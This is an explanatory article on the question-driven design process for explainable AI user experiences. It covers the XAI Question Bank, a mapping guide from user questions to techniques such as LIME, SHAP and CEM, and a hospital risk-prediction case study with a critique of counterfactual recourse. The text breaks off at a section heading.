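# The question-driven design process for explainable AI by Q. Vera Liao and colleagues

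## What problem does the process address, and where do its questions come from?

The question-driven design process is a method for designing the explanations that an artificial intelligence (AI) product gives its users. Q. Vera Liao, Milena Pribić, Jaesik Han, Sarah Miller and Daby Sow, all then at IBM, described it in a 2021 paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. A team using the process asks users what they want to know about the AI, ranks their questions, picks techniques that can answer the important ones, and checks the design against the reasons users gave for asking.

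The method belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Some researchers use the term only for methods that reveal how a model reaches its outputs. Liao and Varshney (2021) prefer a broader definition in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, one that also covers information about the model's training data, performance and uncertainty, because users often want to understand the system as a whole. The question-driven process also uses the broader definition.

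### Opaque models and how people explain them

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. A bank might train one on its old loans to predict whether a new applicant will repay. Some models are simple enough to read. A small decision tree, for example, is a chain of tests, and a loan officer can trace an applicant's path through it. A deep neural network combines its inputs through so many layers of arithmetic that even its builders can't simply read off why it rejected an applicant. Researchers call such models opaque. Teams choose them anyway, mostly because they often predict better, but also because ready-made versions are available and take less work to set up. Liao and Varshney note, however, that readable models can do about as well on well-structured data with meaningful inputs.

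An opaque model needs a separate method to explain it after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. One popular method, LIME, starts from the single case that someone wants explained. It makes many slightly altered copies of that case, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights estimate how much each input, such as an applicant's income or existing debt, counted in that decision. Engineers call the inputs features, and a list of their weights is a feature-importance explanation. SHAP, another widely used method, produces a similar list using a rule from cooperative game theory that divides credit for a prediction among the features, as it would divide a joint payoff among players.

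Used in this way, LIME and SHAP explain one prediction. Someone deciding whether to buy the system would rather know how it treats applicants in general. An engineer can train a small decision tree to imitate the opaque model and show them the tree. Other methods search for changes to the input that would have altered the result, such as the smallest change that would have turned a refusal into a loan.

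Most post-hoc explanations are approximations. The imitation tree will get some applicants wrong, and LIME's formula holds only near the case it explains. Critics have long argued that such explanations can misdescribe what the model computed and that a readable model is safer. Liao and Varshney accept the risk but argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, since a person who only wants to anticipate what the system will do next may manage well with a rough rule, while someone diagnosing a fault may need the actual chain of causes.

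### Selection and translation

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) counted dozens of algorithms for explaining a single prediction, and several companies had already packaged such techniques in free toolkits. The 2021 paper names two difficulties that remain for anyone building a product. They must select a technique that suits their users and system, and translate its raw output into something people can use in their work. For example, a model that predicts flu might come with the explanation that sneezing and headache contributed to the prediction, but Liao and colleagues doubt that this would help a doctor much.

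Both jobs tend to fall to designers, because they find out what users need and then negotiate with the product team's engineers over what is feasible. The published advice on choosing a technique was of little use to them because it was written for data scientists and sorted techniques by development criteria, such as whether a technique applies before or after training. A designer who knew that nurses distrust a risk score, for example, could not use that knowledge to choose an algorithm.

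### Explanations as answers to questions

Liao and colleagues approached selection through an old idea, that an explanation is an answer to a question. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a form of conversation and follows the ordinary rules of conversation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this line of work to explainable AI in a 2019 review of how people explain things to each other. Miller argued that a "why" question usually contains a hidden contrast. A person who asks why the bank refused the loan wants to know why it did so *instead of granting it*, and a full list of contributing factors may not answer that question.

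It follows that nobody can judge an explanation without knowing the question it is meant to answer, and that a designer can describe what users need as a list of questions, in words the users would recognise.

Brian Lim and Anind Dey had already done something like this in 2009 for context-aware applications, meaning software that reacts to circumstances it senses, such as a person's location. They gave crowdworkers scenarios, collected the questions people wanted answered, and sorted them into "intelligibility types". These included why, why not, how and what if, as well as questions about the system's inputs, outputs and certainty.

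### The 2020 interviews

Liao, Gruen and Miller wanted to find out how designers at IBM dealt with explainability, but they expected that many of the designers would not know what the techniques could do. So they rewrote the techniques as a list of questions and used it as a probe, which is material an interviewer shows people to get them talking about their own work.

To build the list of questions, the researchers started from a published survey of post-hoc methods, grouped the methods by the form of explanation a user would see, and worked out which question each form could answer. How, Why, Why not and What if came from Lim and Dey. The researchers derived two more from the methods, How to be that (what would have to change for a different prediction) and How to still be this (what could change without altering the prediction). They then added three categories for facts about the model: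 Data (called Input in the 2020 paper), Performance and Output. Six of the nine categories were therefore included because an existing algorithm could already answer them, and the interviews were partly a check on what such a list would leave out.

The table gives one question per category. The middle column uses the wording of the finished list, called the XAI Question Bank, from the appendix of *Information That Matters* (2024). "Instance" means a single case. The right-hand column gives a similar question about an imaginary loan model.

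| Category | Wording in the bank | Put to a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Global how | How does the system make predictions? | What does it look at when it judges applicants? |
| Why | Why/how is this instance given this prediction? | Why did it refuse this applicant? |
| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | Why did it rate her a high risk and not a medium one? |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | What would she have to change to get the loan? |
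| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | How far could an approved applicant's income fall before the approval lapsed? |
| What if | What would the system predict if this instance changes to…? | What would it predict if she asked for half the sum? |
| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | How many of the people it approves fail to repay? |
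| Data | What is the source of the data? | Whose past loans did it learn from? |
| Output | What does the system output mean? | Does a score of 70 mean a 70 per cent chance of repayment? |

The researchers interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners, nearly all of whom worked on different products, including a clinical decision-support tool, a supply-chain system and chatbots. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The informants first described a product they knew well and listed the questions its users asked about the AI. They then saw the prepared questions on cards and said which ones applied. This order gave them a chance to name questions that the researchers had not thought of.

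The team extracted 607 passages on explainability from about 1,000 minutes of recordings and identified 170 user questions in them. Of these, 124 fitted one of the nine categories. The team set aside 22 of the remaining 46 as too particular to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. They condensed the other 24 into five new questions, filed under "Others": how the system will change over time, how to improve it, why it uses or ignores a certain feature or kind of data, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had with the system. They also added new phrasings to the nine categories, such as a question about the size of the training sample. The finished bank has about 50 questions.

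Fitting 124 of 170 questions is a respectable result for a list that began in the technical literature, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers who drew up the categories also decided which questions fitted them, with one person coding in discussion with the others. More important, the team spoke to no end users. Designers at a single company supplied the questions they remembered or expected users to ask, mostly about products for analysis and decision support. Liao and colleagues say they cannot claim a complete account of what users need, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) later reported needs missing from the question bank.

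The interviews also suggested which questions matter most. "Why" questions came up for every product, typically after the system had done something unexpected. The available techniques often fell short in the way Miller's work would predict. One informant complained that LIME could give a boot cut as the reason a garment would not sell, but could not tell her whether a skinny cut would sell better. To the researchers' surprise, questions about performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom. Many informants hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users struggle to interpret them and because a system may do worse in use than in testing. Only three questions in the whole set were about hypothetical changes. Few commercial products offered that kind of explanation at the time, so the low number may reflect what people knew to ask for more than what they would find useful.

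Users could also ask the same question for different reasons. An informant who worked on the supply-chain tool said that users ask why a delivery will be late so that they can decide what to do next, since they can do nothing about a storm but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Other users wanted to judge how far to trust the system, or to learn how to get better results from it. A designer who records only the question can easily choose an explanation that is correct but useless. The 2021 process has teams collect both the question and the reason for asking it.

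### What designers lacked

Most of the informants wanted to offer better explanations but had trouble getting them built. They did not know the techniques well enough to match them to users' needs, and product teams with a release date were reluctant to spend time on explanations. Data scientists had to agree to do the work, but they and the informants had no easy way to discuss it. In a talk also titled *Questioning the AI*, Liao quoted one informant as saying "everybody's feeling their way in the dark with no lights". Explanations also competed with other goals. Companies wanted to protect proprietary data, and doctors cared most about avoiding interruptions to their workflow. When asked what would help, the informants wanted guidance on identifying which explanations a product needs, as well as concrete examples of solutions to show engineers.

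Two earlier design methods had addressed the first of these requests. Malin Eiband and colleagues published a participatory process in 2018. Designers compare how users believe a system works with how experts think users should understand it, and the gaps show what to explain. The team then works out how to explain it through successive designs. Eiband (2019), in *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems*, gives the example of fitness apps, which generate personal training plans without showing how a plan came about. The dissertation also reports that explanations containing no information can foster trust much as real ones do, which is a good reason to start with what people need to know rather than whether an explanation reassures them. Wolf (2019), in *Explainability scenarios*, proposed that teams write scenarios of people using a planned system, early in development,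 to anticipate what those people might need to understand.

Liao and colleagues wanted to add the step of choosing a technique to meet a need. Their 2020 paper ends with a sketch of how a designer might do this by identifying the main type of user question, looking up the kinds of explanation that answer it, and choosing an algorithm with a data scientist. The 2021 paper develops this sketch into a procedure, with a mapping guide that pairs each question category with techniques.

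Liao is now an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan, according to the university's page *Q. Vera Liao*. She and her four co-authors posted the paper as a preprint in April 2021 and last revised it that September. The 2020 interview study was peer reviewed at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, but the 2021 paper apparently never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Liao calls it a working paper in her slides for another talk, and *Information That Matters* still cited the preprint three years later.

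## How does the process turn users' questions into a choice of technique?

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) started from four requirements, most of which answer complaints from the 2020 interviews. The process had to identify what particular users need to understand in a particular situation, and express it as the type of question they ask (R1). It had to give designers a practical understanding of what each technique can do for a user, without making them learn the algorithms (R2). It had to help designers and AI engineers agree on something both useful and feasible (R3). It had to cover a project from start to finish, with goals the team could keep testing the design against (R4). "Designer" here means anyone who does design or user research, and "AI engineer" means anyone who builds the model.

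The researchers developed the process in workshops with 11 volunteers, who were designers, data scientists and XAI researchers from several product lines of one large technology company. They then showed a slideshow of the process to 10 more practitioners and revised it. For their mapping guide, they drew on published surveys of the field and got comments from five data scientists and XAI researchers.

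Two teams tried the process. A hospital team went through all four steps, while a team building tools for crime analysis was halfway through when the paper came out. The crime analysts configured their own models as well as reading predictions, so they asked questions the question bank doesn't cover, such as what data a model could handle. In response, the researchers made their instructions more flexible. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a method makes sense to practitioners, but everyone consulted worked for the same company, and the paper doesn't compare the process with any other way of choosing explanations.

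### The four steps

The process begins with question elicitation, in which designers interview the people who will use the system. The designers first establish what problem the AI will help with and what it will do, since people struggle to ask about a system they can't picture. Then they ask what questions the AI must answer "to be useful, effective and trustworthy". For each question, they ask why the person wants to know and then "What would a good answer to this question look like?"

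When a team can't reach enough users, Liao and colleagues suggest giving the few available users the XAI Question Bank as a checklist or, early in a project, letting the team pick the questions that seem to apply. No end users contributed to the bank, so a team that picks for its users is checking its own guesses against other people's, and it learns nothing about why anyone would ask a question. For a very novel system, designers can show users a scenario or a rough prototype. They can break a complicated system into stages and ask about each separately.

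In the second step, question analysis, designers turn the interviews into two lists. For one, they group similar questions into categories (the question bank's nine are often enough) and decide which categories matter most. They can count the questions in each category, but a question that only one nurse asks may be the one that prevents a serious mistake. The whole team can also vote, or place the categories on a grid of user value against feasibility. The grid only works if enough team members know the techniques and can judge what is feasible.

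Designers make the other list by grouping the reasons users gave into themes and writing each theme up as a user requirement, such as "help me tell when to ignore the score".

The team keeps the question categories and the user requirements in separate lists because users can ask the same question for different reasons, as the 2020 interviews had shown. Suppose two doctors ask why a patient scored high. The first wants to check whether she missed something in the records, and the second thinks the score is wrong. A list of the factors behind the score would help the first doctor. The second might do better with an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and he could just as easily have asked about the training data. If the team filed each reason under its question, it could build a "Why" feature and never learn that it didn't help the second doctor. The team therefore uses the question categories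 to decide what goes into the design and the user requirements to judge whether the design is good.

Vlases and Morrison (2026) make a similar point formally in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*. They write a user's uncertainty as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the model's output, and φ is the gap in the user's understanding, including the reason for wanting to close it. Only some of the available techniques can resolve a given ω, so a change in φ alone can require a different technique.

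In the third step, designers and AI engineers work together to map questions to modelling solutions. They look up each priority category in the mapping guide and agree on the elements the design must contain, such as "the main factors behind each score". They don't draw a screen yet. The researchers found that engineers on product teams often knew little about explanation algorithms. Such teams need some training first, and the slideshow includes an overview and links to tutorials.

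The last step is iterative design and evaluation. Designers draw up a first version, and the team checks it against the user requirements. Ideally, users try a prototype, rate how well it meets each requirement and discuss what is missing. If no users are available, the team critiques the design against the same requirements. Closing a gap may mean changing the screen, the explanation algorithm or even the model, so the engineers stay involved. A requirement can also become a target for the engineers, who should, for example, work on shortening the algorithm's output if users have to take in an explanation quickly. New questions can come up at this stage and go into the next round. Liao and colleagues set no standard for when a design is good enough, so the team decides.

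### The mapping guide

The guide, condensed below, has one row for each question category. Each row lists the forms an answer could take and techniques that produce them, with links to code libraries.

| Question category | What the explanation could show | Example techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Global how | The model's general logic, as feature weights, rules or a decision tree | Global feature importance, partial dependence plots, an imitation decision tree |
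| Why | The features behind this prediction, a rule the case fits, or similar cases with the same outcome | LIME, SHAP, anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | What would have to change to get the other outcome, what holds the present one in place, or typical cases of the other outcome | CEM, prototype counterfactuals, ProtoDash |
| How to be that | Features that would alter the prediction if they changed, or near-identical cases with a different outcome | CEM, counterfactuals, DiCE |
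| How to still be this | Feature ranges or rules that keep the prediction, or different cases with the same outcome | CEM, anchors |
| What if | How the prediction moves when the user changes an input | Partial dependence plots, ALE, What-if Tool |
| Performance | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, known strengths and limits | Standard metrics, Uncertainty Quantification 360, FactSheets, model cards |
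| Data | Source, size, type, population covered, possible biases | FactSheets, datasheets |
| Output | What the output covers and how to use it | FactSheets, model cards |

Model cards, datasheets and FactSheets are documents that people write. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and a datasheet provides similar information about a dataset. FactSheets are IBM's format for the same kind of record. ProtoDash selects representative examples from the data, and DiCE generates several different versions of a case, each altered in a way that would change the outcome.

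### One patient, several computations

An invented model shows why the rows need different techniques. It predicts whether a patient will need an unplanned hospital admission:

log-odds of admission = −3 + 1.2 (recent emergency visit) + 0.9 (pneumonia risk) + 0.8 (smoker) + 0.03 (age − 60)

Each of the three risk factors counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. Log-odds express probabilities on a scale where contributions can be added. Zero means a 50% risk, and higher numbers mean higher risks. For a 70-year-old with all three factors, the sum is 0.2, which is a risk of 55%. Suppose the hospital flags everyone above 50%.

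**Why did the model flag this patient?** The emergency visit contributed 1.2, the pneumonia risk 0.9, smoking 0.8 and age 0.3. These figures compare the patient with a 60-year-old who has none of the risk factors and whose predicted risk is about 5%. SHAP would normally compare the patient with the average of a set of patients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that for a linear formula with independent inputs, each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If a quarter of patients had a recent emergency visit, this patient's visit would contribute 1.2 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.9. Because the contributions depend on the comparison, even for the same patient and model, a designer who shows them should also show what the comparison is.

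An opaque model has no weights to read off, so SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs came before it, so SHAP calculates each input's contribution by averaging its steps over every possible order. Four inputs have 24 orders, and the number grows so fast that software has to approximate the average. At least before approximation, the contributions add up exactly to the gap between the average prediction and the prediction for this patient, which LIME's usual settings don't guarantee.

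**How could the patient get below the threshold?** Rerunning the model without the emergency visit gives a risk of 27%, without the pneumonia 33%, and without smoking 35%. Any one of these changes would be enough. If the hospital flagged patients at 30% instead, only removing the visit would work by itself, but seeing this from the list of contributions would require doing the sum. Counterfactual methods automate this search, usually looking for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The search also has to be limited to changes that are possible, since a past emergency visit can't be undone.

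CEM is similar but reports two results, which *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. Pertinent positives are a minimal set of features sufficient for the same prediction, and pertinent negatives are a minimal set that must stay absent for the prediction to hold. In the paper's medical example, cough, cold and fever could mean flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. CEM appears in three rows of the guide because the positives show what keeps a prediction in place and the negatives show what would overturn it. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so the two entries under "How to be that" overlap more than their names suggest.

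The original CEM only adds features when it searches for a pertinent negative, but the invented patient would remove one by giving up smoking. To handle this case, an engineer would have to modify the algorithm or record "non-smoker" as a feature that can be added. The guide describes CEM more loosely, as finding features to increase, decrease, add or remove.

The questions "Why not" and "How to be that" share techniques and can differ only slightly. Liao and Varshney suggest that people ask "Why not" when a prediction surprises them and they want to compare it with the one they expected, and "How to be that" when they want a remedy. An answer to "How to be that" should therefore stick to small changes that somebody can make.

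**What if the patient were 75?** Changing the age in the model's input gives the answer, 59%, without a search. The guide mainly suggests a partial dependence plot, which instead shows the average prediction if every patient were 75. If the hospital had only one other patient, who had none of the risk factors and whose risk at 75 would be 7%, the plot would show 33%, which is neither patient's risk. Liao and Varshney's later version of the guide adds individual conditional expectation, which draws a separate line for each patient and would give the 59%.

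**How far could things change before the flag disappeared?** With all three risk factors present, the log-odds stay above zero at any age over about 63. Anchors express this kind of boundary as a rule, here "recent emergency visit, pneumonia risk, smoker, over 63: high risk". A doctor can use the rule to see which other patients the model would classify the same way. However, Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that a dataset may not always contain such rules, whereas CEM can nearly always find its positives and negatives.

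The formula is the answer to a "Global how" question. It doesn't include which patients' data it came from or how often it was wrong, so someone has to test the model and write that information down before questions about data or performance can be answered.

### A table that two professions can use

Earlier guidance sorted techniques by technical criteria, and product designers seem to choose them the same way. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published designs and found that the choice of technique often depended on the type of AI algorithm. The 2020 paper by Liao and colleagues had a table that listed methods and the questions each could answer. The 2021 guide instead lists questions and the methods that can answer each one, so a designer can start from the results of user interviews and arrive at a short list of algorithms.

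The guide also gives the team a boundary object, something designers and engineers can each understand in their own terms without first learning the other's job. A designer can point to the "Why" row and explain what users hope to do with the answer. An engineer can follow the links in the same row to the code and say which techniques would run on the team's model. The guide may also widen the choice of techniques, since one data scientist told the researchers that what "everyone talks about is LIME and SHAP", and those two appear in only one of the nine rows.

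When a row of the guide lists several techniques, the team has to choose one using what it knows about its users and its model. The "Why" row, for example, suggests five techniques, which produce feature lists, rules or examples. A later question bank, in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), narrows the choice a little by also listing the audience for each answer (data analysts, domain experts or data scientists).

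Vlases and Morrison propose that a large language model choose the technique when a user types a question, instead of the design team choosing it in advance. The model would match the question to a question type, such as those in the bank, and call a suitable technique. They sketch this for medical images with four techniques and leave testing to future work. Such a system could ask users about their goals before answering, which a fixed screen can't easily do. But someone would still have to decide which techniques to build and which questions each one answers, so the system would need something like the mapping guide.

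Liao and colleagues call the guide a suggestion and expect teams to extend it. They built it for supervised prediction, in which a model learns from labelled past cases and gives users a prediction or recommendation to inform a decision. They warn that other systems will raise questions the guide doesn't cover. The guide also leaves out technical risks, such as a post-hoc explanation misrepresenting the model.

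A team can avoid some of that danger by asking users what they want to know before it commits to a model. Most of the techniques in the guide exist because engineers can't read the model, whereas arithmetic on the invented formula could answer every kind of question about its predictions. Liao and colleagues therefore suggest that users' questions may justify choosing a simpler model, even one that predicts less well.

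## What happened when a hospital project used it?

In 2020 a team at the company was working with a large hospital on an AI system that would predict which patients were at risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Doctors and nurses would use the predictions to spot high-risk patients and manage their care better. Liao and colleagues joined the project and took the team through all four steps of their process.

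The team had already chosen a recurrent neural network because it predicted well. People can't interpret such a network directly, so the team could only use post-hoc explanations, and it was too late to choose a simpler model in response to users' questions. The network learned mainly from claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mostly covers people aged 65 and over. It based each prediction on a patient's medical history and social and demographic details.

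### Nine interviews

The researchers interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. Five came from the hospital and four were "sponsored users" from the company. The first half of each interview covered how participants currently assessed a patient's risk and what they did to prevent unplanned hospitalisation. The interviewers then asked how an AI system might help. Participants converged on a tool that would flag high-risk patients and help them find a suitable intervention. The interviewers waited until then to ask what participants would want to know about the tool, and why.

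The interviews produced 54 questions, 3 to 12 per person, and 37 comments on the reasons for asking. People's experience with AI affected the number and range of their questions. One sponsored user who had worked extensively with AI systems asked 12. She first asked about the patient, including whether the risk was high because they hadn't taken a drug as prescribed, and then about what she could do about it. When the interviewers asked what would make her comfortable using the system, she asked about the algorithm and the patients in its training data. She wanted a short "cheatsheet" on the method so that she could tell when to rely on her own experience instead.

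Two of the paper's authors sorted the questions with the project's designers. Clinicians rarely phrased their questions as they appear in the question bank. They asked about a patient's other illnesses, or about "sensitivity and specificity", and the people sorting them had to translate each question into its general form before categorizing it. The team then ranked the categories by the number of questions in each, and four became priorities.

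| Question category | Participants who asked | What they wanted to know | What the team decided to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 of 9 | What puts this patient at risk | The patient's features, ranked by their contribution to the score |
| How to be that | 6 of 9 | What they could do to lower the risk | Changes, found by CEM, that would lower the predicted risk |
| Data | 5 of 9 | Whether the training patients resembled their own | Source, size, demographics and gaps in the data |
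| Performance | 4 of 9 | Where the model is less reliable | The uncertainty of each prediction |

The designers in the earlier interview study would not have predicted this list. Only three of the questions they supplied were about hypothetical changes, whereas six of these nine clinicians asked how to reduce the risk. The comparison is loose because the products were different, but it suggests that a team shouldn't let its designers guess what users will ask.

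The analysts grouped the comments about reasons separately and arrived at five user requirements. The explanations should help a clinician to:

1. discover information about the patient that isn't obvious,
2. determine the most actionable next steps in managing the patient,
3. decide whether to spend more time on evaluating or managing the patient,
4. assess how reliable a particular prediction is, and
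5. feel more confident about using the system.

Clinicians who asked "Why" gave reasons that fell under any of the first four. The fifth is a weaker test than the others, because a design could raise clinicians' confidence without giving them good grounds for it.

### From priorities to a first design

Designers and engineers met several times to choose techniques, using an early version of the mapping guide. They quickly decided to answer the "Why" question with a list of features and their contributions, because participants had talked about "risk factors". The guide pointed to LIME and SHAP for producing such a list, but the team reused feature-importance code from a previous project. For the data questions, they planned a pop-up panel describing where the data came from, how many patients it covered, who they were, and which datasets common in such systems were missing.

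The performance questions were harder. Participants asked which patient populations the model might do worse on, or how it handled non-obvious cases, and nobody asked for a standard accuracy figure. The engineers could have written a general description of the model's limitations, but doubted how far it would generalise and how useful it would be. They chose to show the model's uncertainty beside each prediction, in words and as an error bar, so that clinicians would know when not to rely on it.

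The error bar meets the fourth requirement better than it answers the question. A wide bar tells a nurse that one prediction is uncertain, but not that the model is less accurate for, say, patients with kidney disease. A wrong prediction can also have a narrow bar, especially when the patient is unlike those the model learned from.

For "How to be that", the team picked CEM, which searches for changes to a patient's features that would alter the prediction. The team also used CEM to calculate how much each change would move the score. Liao and colleagues thought clinicians could use the top changes to choose next steps, and the sizes of the effects to decide whether a patient needed more of their time. If the effect was small, an intervention might not be worthwhile.

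### A list nobody could act on

The first design showed CEM's output almost unchanged. It listed the features whose change would most reduce the predicted risk, including an emergency-department visit and mood disorders, and gave the size of each reduction.

The team checked this design against the five requirements and found that it failed the second. CEM did not factor in whether anyone could change a feature or what the change would cost, so it proposed removing items from a patient's past. Where change was possible, the list showed clinicians what to change but not how. One participant had warned in the interviews that suggestions had to be plausible and come at a reasonable cost: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July".

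To fix this, the engineers constrained CEM so that it stopped suggesting features the team considered unchangeable. Data scientists and designers then went through the features that CEM suggested most often and, with advice from healthcare experts, linked them to outside guidelines or resources where possible. In the revised prototype, which uses an invented patient, "pneumonia risk" comes with information about the pneumonia vaccine and a link to order it. "Smoking" comes with information on quitting and links to support programmes.

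This episode is the paper's best argument for keeping requirements separate from questions. The team had used a technique that the guide recommends for a priority question category, so by that standard the first design was finished. The team noticed the fault because it also had a record of what clinicians meant to do with the answer.

### Lowering the score and lowering the risk

The revised design still has a deeper problem. A clinician who asks how to reduce a patient's risk is asking about the patient, but CEM finds what would reduce the model's score. This mismatch appeared during the question analysis. The experienced participant had asked whether she could make "some kind of adjustment or accommodation" to the patient's care, and what had been done for similar patients who did well. Neither question mentioned a prediction, but the analysts filed both under "How to be that", which in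 the question bank's wording is about getting a different prediction.

Researchers who study algorithmic recourse, meaning the ways a person can get an unfavourable automated decision reversed, have worked on this gap for years. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, start from the fact that changing one thing usually changes others. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant is at $200,000. From a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would learn that they need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance, which would be enough to qualify. Side effects can also offset the recommended change, leaving the prediction as it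 was. Barring changes to unchangeable features, as the hospital team did, doesn't deal with either case.

Even this causal version of recourse aims to change the model's decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish improving a prediction from improving the outcome. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get past the model but is just as infectious as before. The researchers compared methods on simulated and partly simulated data, where they could calculate what would happen to each person. In the three settings where people could sway the model without improving anything, both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to real improvement close to 0% of the time. In one of these settings, a model judged programmers partly by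 their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The two methods only ever produced recommendations to polish GitHub profiles, for example by posting more changes to code. The researchers' own method produced recommendations to get a degree or more experience.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that most recourse methods still don't consider whether a recommended change improves the true outcome. In medicine, *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* suggests that a counterfactual could give doctors and patients "specific goals", and its example includes a smaller ST-segment depression. This is a reading on a heart trace that is a sign of heart trouble rather than a cause of it.

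A model's score can even move in the wrong direction when an input changes. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe a cardiovascular risk model developed on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medicine, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the input is changed so that she doesn't take the medicine, the predicted risk falls to 8%. The medicine is very unlikely to be harming her. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, and because the model has no record of that history, the prescription acts as a proxy for it. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, report that prediction models commonly get the sign of this effect wrong.

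If an engineer ran CEM on the New Zealand model, it could list the medicine as something to eliminate. The hospital team's constraint wouldn't rule this out, because stopping a medicine is easy. Insurance claims record the care that people received, so a model trained on them could well have the same problem. Liao and colleagues don't disclose enough about the project's model for outsiders to check. People could misread the "Why" panel in the same way. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that people can also mistake measures of a variable's importance for causal effects.

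The links to clinical guidance partly answer this question because they add knowledge that isn't in the model. Doctors have good evidence, independent of any score, that giving up smoking is good for people, and a healthcare expert who saw "blood-pressure medicine" on the list would not link it to advice to stop taking it. So the recommended action is probably sound for the factors that have links.

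But the score still determines which factors a clinician sees, so an action that would help the patient but barely moves the score won't appear. The links also don't correct the numbers. If a model includes both smoking and the lung disease that smoking causes, part of the harm from smoking is counted under lung disease, and the drop in the score from removing "smoking" alone doesn't measure the benefit of quitting. The team hoped clinicians would use that number to decide whether an intervention was worth their time, but a clinician who did so could pass over something worthwhile. Guidance also falls short of what the experienced participant had asked for, which was to know what would work for patients like hers. She already had guidelines and complained that they "are for broader population" and not personalised enough.

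Statisticians are developing models she could use to find out. Sperrin and colleagues start with an ordinary risk prediction at a patient's first visit, then adjust it using separate estimates of the effect of changing a risk factor, which can come from clinical trials. A doctor can compare the patient's risk on a given drug, after a lifestyle change, and with no change. The researchers tested this for cardiovascular disease on the records of 4 million people in the UK, and the predicted risks still closely matched the observed ones.

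It would be harder for unplanned hospitalisation, which has many causes. The method depends on a correct diagram of what affects what, and Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations behind such a diagram. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) say that methods requiring a complete causal model are too demanding for most practical uses. They add that people change between decisions in ways no one records. For example, a student who fails an exam and goes to office hours before the resit may also have slept worse that week. Given these difficulties, asking a few healthcare experts to vet a list is a reasonable choice for a product team with a deadline.

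The risk score can still be useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that non-causal prediction models may be futile or harmful. Such models are meant to estimate how likely an outcome is, and a hospital can use the estimate to decide which patients to look at first. CEM's raw output can also help someone check or contest a decision. König and colleagues point out that this requires an explanation that is faithful to the model, flaws included. A doctor who learned that dropping a medicine would lower the score would have good reason to distrust the score. But the hospital design listed CEM's output as things to do for the patient, a use that required causal evidence.

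### How much the project can prove

Designers took a prototype back to the nine participants, and the team used their comments to improve the system, but Liao and colleagues withheld the final system and the last round of user research as proprietary. They also left out all quotations from the five people at the hospital, so every clinician quoted in the paper came from the company. Readers can see that the process led to a sensible prototype, but not whether doctors understood the explanations or made better decisions with them, or whether any patient stayed out of hospital.

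Favourable results from that last round would have been only limited evidence for the process, because the people judging the design were the same people whose wishes had shaped it. No second team designed explanations for the same system using another method, so the project could not show whether the question-driven process worked better. A good designer might also have noticed without a question bank that past emergency visits can't be changed.

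The team was also unusual because it included several XAI researchers as well as designers, data scientists and engineers, and because the inventors of the process were there to run it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a team with less expertise would find the mapping step harder, and that the process could fail outside the company where they developed it.

The 21 practitioners who gave feedback on the process liked it. They valued the overview of the whole field, and one called the process "a rare opportunity to bring data scientists further into the design process". A designer thought that even a team that couldn't follow the steps would gain a lot from recognising that it had to find out users' questions. The common worry was getting access to users, particularly on fast-moving projects or early in development. But many of these practitioners had helped to develop the method, so their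 approval is weak evidence that it produces good explanations.

The second project, in crime analytics, gives a little evidence from outside medicine. The question bank had no category for the analysts' questions about configuring their models, but the team could still collect and sort them, so the first two steps seem to work for a different kind of tool. The team had not yet reached the mapping step, which would have been harder because the guide has no row for such questions.

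## What have later studies found about the questions and the techniques paired with them?

The case for the process depends on whether the question bank covers what users want to know, whether the techniques in the mapping guide answer those questions, and whether teams that follow the four steps build better products. Since 2021, researchers have checked the question bank with people using or judging AI systems and have shown clinicians several of the techniques, but there is much less evidence about the products.

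### Questions missing from the bank

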